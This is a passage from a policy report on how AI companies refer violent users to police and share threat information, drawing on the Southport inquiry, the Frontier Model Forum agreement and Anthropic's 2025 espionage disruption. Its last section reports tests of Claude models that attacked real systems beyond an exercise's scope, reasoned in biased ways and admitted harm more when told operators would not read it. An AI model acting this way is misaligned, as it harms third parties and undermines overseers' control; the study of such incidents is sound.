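On 17 March 2022, police found him on a bus with a knife. He told them he had wanted to stab someone, and he mentioned making poison. The two probationary constables who dealt with him knew little of his history and took him home. Two months earlier he had ordered castor beans, from which he later made the poison ricin. Fulford concluded that officers with even a basic understanding of his past would have arrested him, and that police would probably then have searched his home.

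It takes no hindsight to see that a boy with a knife who says he wanted to stab someone is dangerous. But after a massacre, hindsight can easily make every earlier mistake look decisive. Fulford's wider conclusion, that proper arrangements from 2019 would very probably have prevented the attack, is less certain because it depends on several agencies acting well for more than four years.

Fulford asked the inquiry's second phase to consider a single lead agency and a risk assessment that all the services could use. He thought that giving every agency access to every other agency's records was probably unachievable, for reasons of both principle and practicality. A shared assessment is better, because a teacher needs to know that a pupil has threatened to kill someone but does not need the pupil's medical notes.

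The government accepted every recommendation addressed to it. According to the Home Office's *Government Response to Phase 1 of the Southport Inquiry* (2026), a senior police officer must now approve the closure of any repeat referral to Prevent. The government also plans to make it a crime to plan a mass-casualty attack, which would help the police act against people with no terrorist ideology. A new data system is replacing the 50-year-old Police National Computer, which should make it easier for officers like those at the bus to see other forces' records. But the government has not yet chosen a lead agency. The inquiry's second report is due in spring 2027.

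### Lessons for reports from AI companies

A company's report could easily follow the same path. Even if OpenAI promptly sends the relevant messages to the correct police force, the police can forward them to a service that closes the case. Before relying on a recipient, a company should find out who will be responsible for the case after the first visit. That person needs the authority to make other agencies report back, because a contact who only forwards emails would repeat the problem in Lancashire.

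The written report should be hard to water down, so it should quote the user's clearest statements of intent, mention any earlier ban or referral at the top, and carry a reference number that stays with the case.

AI companies may also hold the kind of evidence that agencies lacked in the Southport case. Rudakubana claimed that he had looked only at the same material as other pupils or followed links they sent him. His school's search log for a single day contradicted this claim, showing repeated searches for gory injuries, but no police force received the log until after the attack. Chat logs can likewise help an officer check what someone says during a home visit.

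The officer still has to interpret chat logs with care. Several agencies in Southport used Rudakubana's autism to explain away his violence. Fulford rejected any general link between autism and violence, but thought that autism increased the risk in Rudakubana's case. Officers could similarly use the word "role-play" to explain away what they read in a chat log. That explanation may be correct, but someone should check it before closing the case.

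Many of the users AI companies report will have no clear ideology, so counter-terrorism police may decide that these cases belong elsewhere. Anderson recommends that Prevent accept people fascinated by extreme violence even if they have no fixed ideology, and that it share a "big front door" with other violence-prevention services. This would suit AI companies because a reviewer often cannot tell from a chat whether the user needs a counter-terrorism officer, a psychiatrist or neither.

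OpenAI should review closed cases after lowering its threshold, and there is a British precedent for doing so. According to Westminster Brief's *Southport Inquiry*, a minister told Parliament that the Home Office and counter-terrorism police had reassessed historical cases for changes in risk.

### OpenAI and YouTube give evidence

The inquiry's second phase deals with people at risk of committing extreme violence whose main motive is not ideological. In November 2026 it heard from Brian Fishman, OpenAI's head of strategic risks policy. Fishman said that experts in the company's legal team make the judgement calls about referrals and that the process had improved since Tumbler Ridge, according to Head Topics' *Southport Inquiry*.

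This fills a gap in OpenAI's published account. It is also slightly worrying, because at the company's 2025 meeting lawyers had argued for fewer referrals. But Head Topics is a news aggregator that misdates the Tumbler Ridge shooting in the same article, so its paraphrase may not be exact. The article does not give the number of OpenAI's recent referrals that went to British police or describe what the police found.

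The inquiry also discussed a list of more than 30 attacks and plots compiled by Tech Against Terrorism, which studies how extremists use technology. Novinky.cz's *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých* reports that the organisation links these cases to more than 70 deaths. The list shows that attackers use AI, but not how many of them a company could have reported in time or how many would have attacked without AI. Adam Hadley, the organisation's director, pointed out that people can download some models and remove their safeguards. If they run one on their own computer, no company sees the conversation and nobody can refer it.

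LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears* reports that Alexander Rawle, YouTube's head of UK public policy, told the inquiry the authorities would be "inundated" if the company reported every instance of hate speech it removed. He added that nobody had asked YouTube to do this. The inquiry's lawyer, Nicholas Moss, had asked about incitement and weapons as well as hate speech, and seemed to suspect that the police would want such reports.

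Rawle is probably right about reporting everything, but a company can report a small selection. Prevent has handled an average of about 6,000 referrals a year, while OpenAI's recent rate is about 800 a year worldwide. British police could cope with their share of those, but might not if every large platform sent them everything its software flagged.

### Four places to send a warning

A company could contact the police directly, report to a national clearing house, send cases to an independent body that screens them first, or arrange help without involving the police. No country has tested all four side by side for AI conversations, so the table gives judgements rather than measurements.

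| Route | Speed | Expertise | Privacy | Cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct police contact | Minutes or hours | Good on weapons and criminal history, weaker on mental health | Police receive private messages immediately | A frightening visit, an arrest or a lasting police record |
| National clearing house | Hours, if staff work around the clock | Grows as staff see many cases | One body holds files on many harmless people | A backlog in which real plans wait behind false ones |
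| Independent screening body | Hours or days | Can combine clinicians and threat assessors | Police see only the cases that pass | A delay, or the dismissal of a real plan |
| Help without police | Immediate for automatic steps | Depends on who responds | The state may learn nothing, but the family may | Usually mild for harmless users, severe if a real attacker gets no other attention |

#### Direct police contacts

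After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI promised Canada direct contacts with Canadian police. A direct contact is the best route for a user who says he is walking to a school with a gun, because every other route adds a delay. It is much less suitable for a teenager who has spent weeks asking for stories about massacres. The police might need a psychologist's advice before deciding whether to visit, and a company's contact at a national force may not know the local services. The contact should be a staffed desk with a duty officer and links to health services, so that a report does not depend on one person answering the phone.

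#### A national clearing house

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US non-profit, runs the CyberTipline. Van Dort proposes a similar body for violent threats, which would save each developer from having to find the right police force in every country. The National Crime Agency did part of this job in the Southport case by getting Childline's warning to Lancashire within a day.

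A clearing house could also connect reports that look weak on their own. Suppose OpenAI reports a massacre story, Roblox reports a simulated shooting, and a shop reports an odd purchase of gun parts. Each company might reasonably doubt its own report, but staff who receive all three about one person should take them seriously. To match reports, the clearing house has to keep names, including those of many people who never planned anything. It should delete weak reports after a fixed period unless new evidence arrives, and it should not let employers search them.

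The other danger is that companies send too many reports. To discourage this, the clearing house could publish the share of each company's reports that prove useful and send back reports that lack the context an investigator needs.

#### An independent screening body

A panel of clinicians, former police officers and specialists in online behaviour could review a company's cases before the police see any of them. This would protect more harmless users than direct police contact would, and the panel would have no commercial interest in the outcome. It could also tell the company if its own reviewers are too cautious or too quick to call the police.

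The main difficulty for a screening body is that the facts it most needs, such as earlier police visits and access to guns, are in police files. Without them, it would know little more than OpenAI's own staff. It could give the police a person's name and ask whether they hold relevant records, then share the conversation only if the answer increased the concern.

Even an expert screening body would need a deadline for each decision and a duty to keep a case until someone else accepts it. The forensic mental-health service in Southport was probably the best qualified of the agencies to assess danger to others, yet it said it could add little until Rudakubana had an autism diagnosis, and then closed his case. He received the diagnosis more than nine months later. The company should also be able to bypass the screening body in an emergency.

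#### Help without police

The mildest steps, such as the automatic chat endings and account pauses that OpenAI announced in October 2026, can start before anyone is sure of the danger. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is also working on alerting parents when it pauses a teenager's account. Parents are currently alerted only after OpenAI deactivates the account, so the new alerts would reach them earlier.

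Alerting parents is not always enough, as Rudakubana's case shows. By late July 2024 his parents knew that he was collecting weapons and still wanted to attack someone outside the home, but they did not tell the authorities because they wanted to keep him out of care or custody. Fulford concluded that if they had reported what they knew, Rudakubana would not have been free to carry out the attack. Many parents would act on an alert, and some would prevent a tragedy, but a company should not close a serious case just because it has told the parents.

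An adult user could name a trusted friend in advance for the company to contact in a crisis. This seems most useful for people who fear losing control of themselves, since someone carefully planning an attack has little reason to sign up.

A crisis line counsellor can ask whether the person has a gun and where it is, which OpenAI's reviewers cannot do. Childline was useful without starting with the police, and it contacted the authorities on the day Rudakubana mentioned the knife. ChatGPT could offer a similar conversation with a person to users who talk about hurting others, as it already does for users at risk of suicide. The user would need to know beforehand that the counsellor may call the police if someone's life is in danger.

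These routes work best together. An immediate threat should go straight to the police, while unclear but serious cases should go to people who can examine them within a day or two. Milder signs justify help that does little harm if the company has misunderstood. A clearing house could receive and sort the first two groups, provided it is open all night.

### Do visits and case management prevent violence?

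The harm from an unnecessary police visit ranges from embarrassment to death. In December 2017, after a hoax caller reported a killing and hostages at a house in Wichita, Kansas, a police officer shot dead Andrew Finch, an unarmed man who lived there and had nothing to do with the call. Such deaths are rare, and most visits end without violence, but a system that sends police on thousands of unnecessary visits will eventually cause serious harm.

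A justified visit can have unwelcome effects too. Two days after the police visited Rudakubana, his school permanently excluded him. His counsellor reported that he seemed very angry about the exclusion, and two months later he returned to attack the school. The exclusion may not have caused the attack, since he had already talked about killing a pupil, and the school had good reason to remove a boy who carried knives. But whoever makes such a decision should plan for how the person will react.

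The benefits of joint case management are hard to measure. When it works, there is no public inquiry, and nobody can be certain that the person would otherwise have become violent. Southport is evidence that poor case management can fail badly, but not that good case management prevents attacks. Anderson wrote in July 2025 that a major independent evaluation of Channel was under way.

A trial to test whether case management prevents violence would have to be very large. Suppose that one in 500 people referred to a panel would commit serious violence without help, and that good case management halves this risk. Researchers would need about 23,500 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The total, 47,000, is more than three times the number of people Channel panels have considered since 2015. It would also be hard to justify withholding help from half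 the participants.

Outcomes more common than killings are easier to study, such as whether people give up weapons, return to school, accept treatment or make further threats. Improvement in these would be decent evidence that a team is helping, even if its effect on killings remained uncertain. For now, the case for joint management rests mainly on common sense and on failures like Southport. That justifies trying it carefully, but not assuming that every extra referral makes the public safer.

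### Why the company needs to hear back

Feedback from the police would show a company where its threshold is wrong. Suppose OpenAI sorts 200 referrals by how strong the evidence looked and the police later tell it which users had real plans:

| Strength of evidence | Referrals | Real plans | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| Moderate | 60 | 15 | 25% |
| Weak | 60 | 1 | 1.7% |

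Overall, 28% of these invented referrals were correct, but only 1.7% of the weak ones were, slightly below the 2% break-even point in the earlier example. If the company saw only the overall figure, it might lower its threshold further when it should consider raising it.

One quarter's results would be too few to estimate precisely what share of referrals involve real plans. With one real plan in 60 referrals, the long-run share could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 9%. The company would need to collect results for longer or combine them with other developers' results, which is another reason to have a clearing house.

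Police findings are also imperfect evidence, because an officer who finds nothing may have visited a harmless novelist or someone who had hidden a gun before the visit. The police should therefore distinguish between finding good evidence that the user was harmless and finding no evidence of a plan. They could send the company one of a few short codes, such as "credible plan", "needed other help", "no danger found" or "could not locate", without disclosing a diagnosis or the details of an investigation.

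Feedback on referrals doesn't cover the dangerous users whom the company dismissed. To find those, the police would have to ask developers, after a serious attack or a foiled plot, whether they had ever flagged the suspect. OpenAI already checks its records in some cases. After the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it told the police about an account that it believed belonged to the accused gunman, according to Newsmax's *Florida AG, Canada Suits Target ChatGPT After Mass Shootings* (2026). If developers did this routinely and recorded which accounts their reviewers had dismissed, they could count some of the dangerous users they missed as well as their false alarms.

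British public services have not settled how to tell each other what happened to a referral. Fulford recommended that police and other professionals receive feedback when Prevent closes a referral, unless there are strong reasons against it. In July 2026 the Home Office said that counter-terrorism police were still examining the legal implications of giving this feedback routinely, and that new guidance was due in the autumn. Any such arrangement should include AI companies. If the police establish that a user was harmless, the company can restore the account and correct its record, so that the same misunderstanding does not lead to a second police visit.

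## How companies share information about attackers and flaws

Many people who use OpenAI's or Anthropic's models have no account with either company. They use a product that a deployer has built on the developer's model, such as a school's tutoring tool or a bank's help page. If the developer's software flags one of these users, the developer may not know whom to report, so the companies have to exchange information before anyone can act.

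### Developers and deployers

A deployer usually connects its product to a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets its software send text to the model and receive a reply. When a pupil types a question into a tutoring tool, the tool sends it to the developer with the deployer's instructions. The developer can read the text and knows which customer sent it, but doesn't know who the pupil is. The school does, but may never read the conversation.

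OpenAI and Anthropic both let deployers attach a code identifying the user to each request. A deployer can make the code by hashing the user's email address, which turns it into a string of characters that is hard to reverse. The same address always produces the same code, so the developer can see, for example, that 40 worrying messages in two weeks came from one person. If the developer's abuse monitoring flags the messages, the developer can send the code to the deployer, which can look up the user. The developer can also block that user without cutting off the deployer's other customers.

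Hashing an email address does not fully hide it, because anyone with a long list of addresses can hash them all and look for a match. A random code that only the deployer can look up is safer, but two deployers would give the same person different codes, so the developer could not see that someone blocked in one product had moved to another. If a deployer sends no codes at all, the developer sees thousands of people's messages under one account, and its only strong measure is to suspend the deployer's entire account.

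Abuse monitoring also depends on stored text. OpenAI has normally kept API conversations for up to 30 days to check for misuse. Some customers with confidential data, such as hospitals and law firms, negotiate zero-retention contracts, under which the developer does not keep the text after the model replies. Software can still check each message as it arrives, and the developer may keep the result, but no reviewer can read the conversation later. Violent plans often become visible only over several days, so these contracts remove the evidence reviewers need most. A better contract would require the deployer to keep the text and name someone who must read it when the developer sends an alert.

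A cloud host can be a third company involved, along with the model's developer and the business using the model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to other developers' models, and Amazon has told customers of its Bedrock service that the models' developers cannot see customers' prompts. If Anthropic bans an attacker who then reaches Claude through a Bedrock customer, Anthropic has to rely on Amazon or that customer to notice the attacker.

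The EU's AI Act will require deployers to report problems only if they use "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately, and then the authorities. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market. It may be a small software firm that built its product on another company's model, so the warning may never reach the model's developer. The rules were written for dangerous systems, so they would not normally require a shop to report a customer who tells its chatbot about a planned attack.

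Developers also need to warn deployers. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues write in *AI Security Priorities* (2026) that there are few established norms or channels for the leading developers to share security knowledge with the companies that use their models. A deployer may therefore keep running a product with a flaw that the model's developer already knows about.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

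Rival developers have a written agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's six members, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed it in March 2025. It is voluntary, and the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes it as narrowly scoped to manage risks to national security and public safety, including chemical, biological, nuclear and advanced cyber threats. Members may share three kinds of information:

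| Category | What it covers | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Weaknesses in a model's safety, security or intended function | A prompt that makes several models ignore their safeguards |
| Threats | Attempts to get into a model without permission or to manipulate it | Network addresses that an attacker uses |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause harm on a large scale | A new model's unexpected skill at breaking into networks |

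Before the agreement, the Forum had tried smaller exchanges. When Anthropic prepared to publish several jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards), and when OpenAI published reports on misuse, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies.

The agreement also limits what a recipient may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, including detecting threats, testing models, improving safeguards, preparing for incidents and doing safety research. A company that receives a rival's collection of jailbreaks may therefore train its own model to resist them, but may not use them to win the rival's customers. These limits help protect trade secrets. The Forum says it has also built legal and technical systems to keep exchanges confidential and within antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors.

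Disclosure to the police is not among the permitted uses. Those uses include building profiles of "threat actors", so a company could probably use a shared warning to find and ban an attacker on its own service. It is less clear whether the company could give the attacker's name to an investigator. The full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot check whether it has an exception for emergencies or what happens to a member that misuses a rival's information.

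The Frontier Model Forum has published little about the results of this sharing. Its February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. They have also used the channel to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. In May, the Forum added that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies. It did not say how many warnings members had sent or describe a case in which one company's warning stopped an attack at another.

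The jailbreaks have to stay secret, but the Forum could publish totals and typical delays without helping attackers. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) said the details of how companies implement and use the agreement were unclear. The Forum's two documents from 2026 have clarified the agreement's rules more than how companies use it.

Studies of companies' promises cannot establish whether companies share this information, because they rely on what the companies publish. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises made to the US government from 2023 onwards, including a promise to share information with governments and other companies about dangers and attempts to defeat safeguards. They divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions,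 four of them about sharing, and gave a point only if a company's own public documents showed that it had kept its word.

The average score across all eight promises was 53%. The Forum's six members had the six highest scores, but that doesn't show that membership made them keep their promises. They include some of the world's largest companies, which may have scored higher because they publish more. Wang and colleagues also collected evidence only up to December 2024, three months before the Forum's agreement.

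*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives Amazon 75% for sharing information with other companies and governments. The score is based on Amazon's written safety framework, which mentions sharing with many kinds of organisation and names the Forum as a channel, so a company could earn the same score without ever sending a warning.

### Model copying and antitrust law

The best-known use of the Forum's channel is to counter a threat to safety and to the companies' profits. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation". In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. This often costs much less than building an equally good model from scratch. Distillation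 is a normal technique when the teacher's owner agrees, but the US companies accuse Chinese competitors of doing it without permission.

Bloomberg's account came from people familiar with the matter. OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from the Washington research institute FDD, describes an announcement by the three companies, which makes the arrangement sound more formal than Bloomberg's reporting supports.

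Two months later, the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, described members' cooperation to Congress in more modest terms. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes him as saying that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". Both descriptions can be true, because companies can tell each other what suspicious accounts look like without agreeing on what to do about them.

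*Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026) argues that copying is dangerous because the student model gains the teacher's abilities but not the safeguards around it, and that once somebody releases such a model openly, criminals can use it without any company watching. But US officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit, according to Bloomberg. So the case is little evidence of how quickly these companies would help each other when a warning protects only the public.

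Antitrust law is a concern because rivals could use shared customer data to fix prices or divide the market. In 2014, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust problems. FDD notes that this assurance did not cover information that reveals important business details or affects prices. In late 2024, the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. A company's lawyers may now need weeks to approve an exchange that researchers want the same day.

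Companies may also use antitrust law as an excuse not to share information. Just Security acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may limit cooperation too. An anonymous signal that a particular account has attacked a model reveals almost nothing about prices. The legal risk is greater if companies jointly agree to refuse someone service, which could look like a boycott, so each company should decide independently whether to ban an account.

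To ease companies' fears about sharing information, the US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts them from antitrust law when they exchange certain information about cyber threats for defensive purposes. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) supports a similar exemption for the leading AI developers, because sharing information in real time would also help them deal with many of the risks they face.

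A bipartisan bill introduced on 23 July 2026, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, would protect companies that share information or help each other to address six kinds of risk. These include theft of models by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, help with weapons of mass destruction, and losing the ability to oversee an AI system or switch it off. Companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only to reduce those risks. Just Security's favourable description of the bill discloses that the writers' organisation advised the bill's sponsors. As described there, none of the six risks would normally include one person planning a shooting with an ordinary gun.

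### The 2025 espionage campaign

A developer can do a lot about an attacker before any rival helps. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the company noticed suspicious activity on its service in mid-September 2025. Its threat intelligence team, which investigates real misuse of Claude, found that a group was using Claude Code, the company's coding tool, to break into other organisations' networks.

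The investigators spent about ten days working out how far the operation reached. They banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations and passed information to the authorities. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government, and that AI carried out 80–90% of the work. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded. Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group, and published its findings on 13 November, about two months after the first alarm.

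Anthropic was well placed to warn the victims because the group had to tell Claude where each target network was, which left a record in Anthropic's logs. A violent user, by contrast, may never name a victim. The suspected attackers were also beyond the reach of US police, and banning their accounts didn't remove any access they had already gained. Only the victims could secure their networks, so telling them was probably more urgent than telling the police.

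The CNAS (2026) brief, from a Washington think tank, cites Anthropic's detection of the attack through its own monitoring to argue for more sharing between AI companies and government. The argument is reasonable, since a target may see only unusual traffic on its own network while Anthropic can see the same attacker working on 30 targets at once. But the other parties also depended heavily on one company's decisions about what to tell them and when.

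The public report was more useful for understanding the danger than for finding the attackers. Some security researchers complained that it left out the technical traces, such as network addresses, that a company needs to search its own records. Anthropic may have shared these privately with victims and other developers, but outsiders cannot tell which rivals, if any, received them in September and which only read about the campaign in November.

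Waiting two months after detection to publish was not a mistake in itself, because an earlier announcement might have warned the attackers while investigators were still tracing them. But other developers could have searched for the same group without announcing it. The Forum's agreement seems to permit this kind of work, because the attackers had manipulated a model and used it for large-scale hacking.

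### When a violent user changes companies

The Forum's three categories fit a violent individual much less well. If OpenAI bans someone for describing a planned shooting, that person can open an account with another developer the same afternoon. Van Rootselaar opened a second account with OpenAI itself. Her questions about guns were not an attempt to gain unauthorised access to a model, and advice about a gun part is not one of the capabilities the Forum is most concerned with. Her habit of presenting violent requests as fiction might count as a way around ChatGPT's safeguards, so the agreement might have let OpenAI tell its rivals about that method, but it is unclear whether OpenAI could have told them about her.

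Lantern, a programme through which companies share information about online child sexual exploitation, comes closer to what is missing. The Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against such exploitation, launched it in 2023 after a two-year pilot, and the first companies included Discord, Google, Meta, Roblox and Snap. Someone who targets children may find them on a gaming platform, move the conversation to a messaging service and store images on a third site, so each company sees only part of the activity.

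When a company in Lantern finds an account that has broken its rules on child exploitation, it can share "signals" such as an email address, a username, a link or the digital fingerprint of an abusive image. Another company can then look for them on its own service. A match is a reason to investigate but does not prove abuse, and the second company has to apply its own rules before it removes an account or reports it to the authorities. During the pilot, the file-hosting company Mega shared links that led Meta to remove more than 10,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts and pages.

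Several of Lantern's safeguards would transfer easily to violent threats. Companies have to apply to join, sign a formal agreement and train the staff who use the signals. The Tech Coalition also commissioned an assessment of the programme's effects on human rights and publishes yearly reports. A company that receives a signal has to look at what the person has done on its own service, so it shouldn't automatically repeat another company's mistake.

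But those safeguards work well for child abuse images partly because a second company can check the image. It cannot confirm that a violent story is a plan. If it receives only a name and the word "violence", its staff may treat the first company's doubtful judgement as a fact.

Suppose that one in 100 people banned for violent content is planning an attack, compared with one in a million users overall. A rival company that receives a signal about such a ban should then put the chance that the new user is planning an attack at about 1%. That is enough to justify reading the user's flagged messages, but it is below the 2% at which a police referral would do more good than harm in the earlier example.

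Suppose the user writes something that planners are 20 times as likely to write as harmless people are. With the signal, the odds are 1/99 × 20, or about 0.2, which is a chance of 17%. Without the signal, the chance after the same message would be about one in 50,000. The improvement would be smaller if the first company had banned the user for similar messages, because the two pieces of evidence would overlap.

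The law would also affect the design. If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, companies can share account records, such as email addresses, with each other more freely than the contents of conversations. The Act's emergency exception for contents would not help, because it covers only disclosures to government. The EU's data protection law restricts the records private companies can keep about criminal offences, so a European version would probably need its own legal basis.

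The safest version would share information only about users whom a developer had already referred to the police. At its recent rate, OpenAI, the largest chatbot company, would share information about roughly 800 people a year. If the police found someone harmless, the developer could withdraw the signal from every company that received it. But this version would have missed Van Rootselaar, whom OpenAI banned without telling the police. A better version would also include users whom trained reviewers had seriously considered referring, but leave out people banned only for violent stories.

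Each signal should contain a hashed identifier, a short code for the kind of concern and an expiry date. The chats should stay with the developer that flagged them unless a court order or an emergency justifies moving them. Users would also need a way to correct mistakes. A user who has lost accounts with several developers may not know that a single report led to every closure, and may spend months appealing to the wrong company. The company that sent the signal should have to handle the appeal and tell every company that received the signal the result.

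Even a well-designed programme would miss anyone who changes their email address and phone number, or who runs a model on their own computer. It would be most useful against people who act impulsively or don't expect companies to share information.

### The proposed AI sharing centre

In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan proposed a broader channel, an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), to be led by the Department of Homeland Security. Similar centres exist in finance, energy and health care, where member organisations pool warnings about attacks and often exchange them with the government. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the AI-ISAC would be the first such centre for a technology rather than an industry.

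Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 specialists from industry, government and civil society to rank ways of improving AI security. They ranked better sharing of information and incidents second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter attacks on AI companies. The ranking reflects expert opinion, and the success of a centre for sharing information would depend on details that the ranking doesn't cover.

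The most basic of these is membership. *AI Integrity* (2026) objects that the Action Plan's centre would serve critical industries that use AI, such as banks and energy companies, but leave out the companies that develop the most advanced models. It proposes a centre for those developers, the operators of their data centres and national security agencies. In February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), spoke of supporting the AI industry, which seems closer to this proposal.

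Both AI developers and the organisations that use their systems should belong to the centre, because a hospital may notice an attack before the developer does. Small developers should belong too, because an attacker whom the large companies have banned will naturally look for a model at a company with fewer security staff. Just Security points out that no start-ups belong to the Forum, and neither does SpaceXAI. If the centre charges membership fees, as Gekker and colleagues suggest it might, it should keep them low for small companies.

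A larger membership makes leaks more likely, so Gekker and colleagues also suggest tiers of access. For example, every member might receive a warning that criminals are using stolen accounts, along with advice on how to spot those accounts. Only developers that can test and repair a model would receive a working jailbreak. Secret intelligence about a foreign government would go to the few employees with security clearance. Deployers in the lowest tier still need warnings detailed enough to act on, because general advice to be careful doesn't help them.

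Companies will also want protection from lawsuits if they share information in good faith. Gekker and colleagues recommend considering such protection, and the 2015 cybersecurity law offers a model. It requires companies to remove personal information not directly related to the threat before they share, which would be a sensible condition for an AI centre too. But a company that shares a flaw should still face the consequences of having ignored it, or companies could use the centre to hide negligence.

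In November 2026, CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reported that the 2015 law was due to expire in December. If it does, companies will lose both the antitrust exemption and protection for some defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping rules.

Some experienced organisations would rather not create a new centre. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, from the information technology industry's sharing centre, IT-ISAC, argues for using existing centres instead. Meserole told Congress that building on trusted relationships would be faster than starting new institutions. Both run channels that a new centre might compete with, but their argument is still good for ordinary cyberattacks, because a bank that already gets warnings from its own industry's centre doesn't need a second copy. The existing centres are less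 suited to jailbreaks, manipulated training data or an AI agent that exceeds its instructions, because few of their members have the expertise or access to study these problems.

Progress has been slow. In February 2026, Andersen said a draft memo was still circulating among government agencies and that there was no timeline. He described the remaining questions as an "ongoing policy dialogue", according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). By early December, there was still no public sign that the centre had opened.

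The government has moved faster on a narrower project, Gold Eagle, which it launched in July 2026. AI developers, software makers and operators of critical services use this clearinghouse to coordinate their work on software flaws. It is meant to stop companies from wasting effort on the same flaws, and to have government and industry engineers decide which to fix first (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, participation is voluntary and CISA helps manage it. Gold Eagle deals with flaws that AI models find in other software. It isn't a place to report a dangerous user, and it doesn't replace the wider exchange of information about attackers that the AI-ISAC would provide.

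Who in government will lead is also unclear. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) covers an August report that proposed making CISA the lead agency for protecting the AI industry. But the White House left CISA out when it formed its AI task force, according to *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* (Geller, 2026). Experts told Geller that without CISA, the task force could struggle to work with the operators of critical services. The task force has since discussed national standards for how AI developers share cybersecurity information.

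Andersen had said the government wanted to get the centre right so that companies would not feel the need to set up their own parallel group. By September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were reportedly planning an independent standards body that would write guidelines for reporting AI safety and security incidents, according to Stocktwits' *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. The companies had first wanted the federal government to oversee the body, but that partnership stalled.

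## What a developer does when the model itself is the suspect

A developer that suspects its own model has a record of every action the model took. The developer can also stop a copy of the model halfway through a task, ask the copy what it is doing, and run the same task again with one detail changed. But the developer is investigating its own product, and what it finds may damage its business.

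### Malice, error, role-play or a confused test

A model that breaks into a real company during a security exercise may be pursuing an aim its developer has forbidden. It may also have mistaken the company for part of the exercise, played a role set by the prompt, or followed a badly designed test. The developer can test these explanations by changing the evidence or instructions and running the model again. A mistaken model should stop once it has good evidence that the target is real. A model playing a role should recognise real systems when it meets them outside the fictional scene. If the test is at fault, clearer instructions should stop the behaviour. A model with a forbidden aim might hide its actions, behave differently when it seems to be unobserved, or pursue things the task does not require.

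Anthropic tried versions of all these tests on Claude Mythos 5, the model that published a malicious software package during an exercise. Separate copies of the model looked at each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation and judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's written reasoning had clearly acknowledged such evidence at only 1% of its steps. So the model could tell real systems from simulated ones, but it rarely did so during the exercise.

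The researchers then returned to the point just before the model committed to its plan and added signs that the target was real. The model now acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from 11%, but it still went on acting outside its test environment in about 45% of reruns, with or without the new signs. An honest mistake can't explain that, though a confusing test explains more of it. When the researchers inserted a reminder that only the named targets were in scope, the model stopped at once in 90% of reruns. If it had taken three more steps since the reminder, it stopped in only 40%.

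There was little evidence of malice. The model never tried to hide its actions, and it pursued no goal beyond the exercise. It was about twice as likely to admit possible harm when told that its operators would not read the answer (27% against 13%), which is a little worrying. Anthropic concluded that the model had two faults, biased reasoning and recklessness. It interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and it continued even when doing so might hurt someone.

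Two other models in the incidents behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. In reruns, it was much less likely to continue when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model stopped on its own when it realised its target was real, and Anthropic cited this in July as a reason for cautious optimism. But when the researchers reran that model from earlier points, it usually continued the attack.

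Even many good outcomes don't rule out misbehavior. A model that behaves well in 300 reruns could still plausibly misbehave in as many as 1% of such tasks, and a popular model may do the same kind of task millions of times.

### How far to trust the logs

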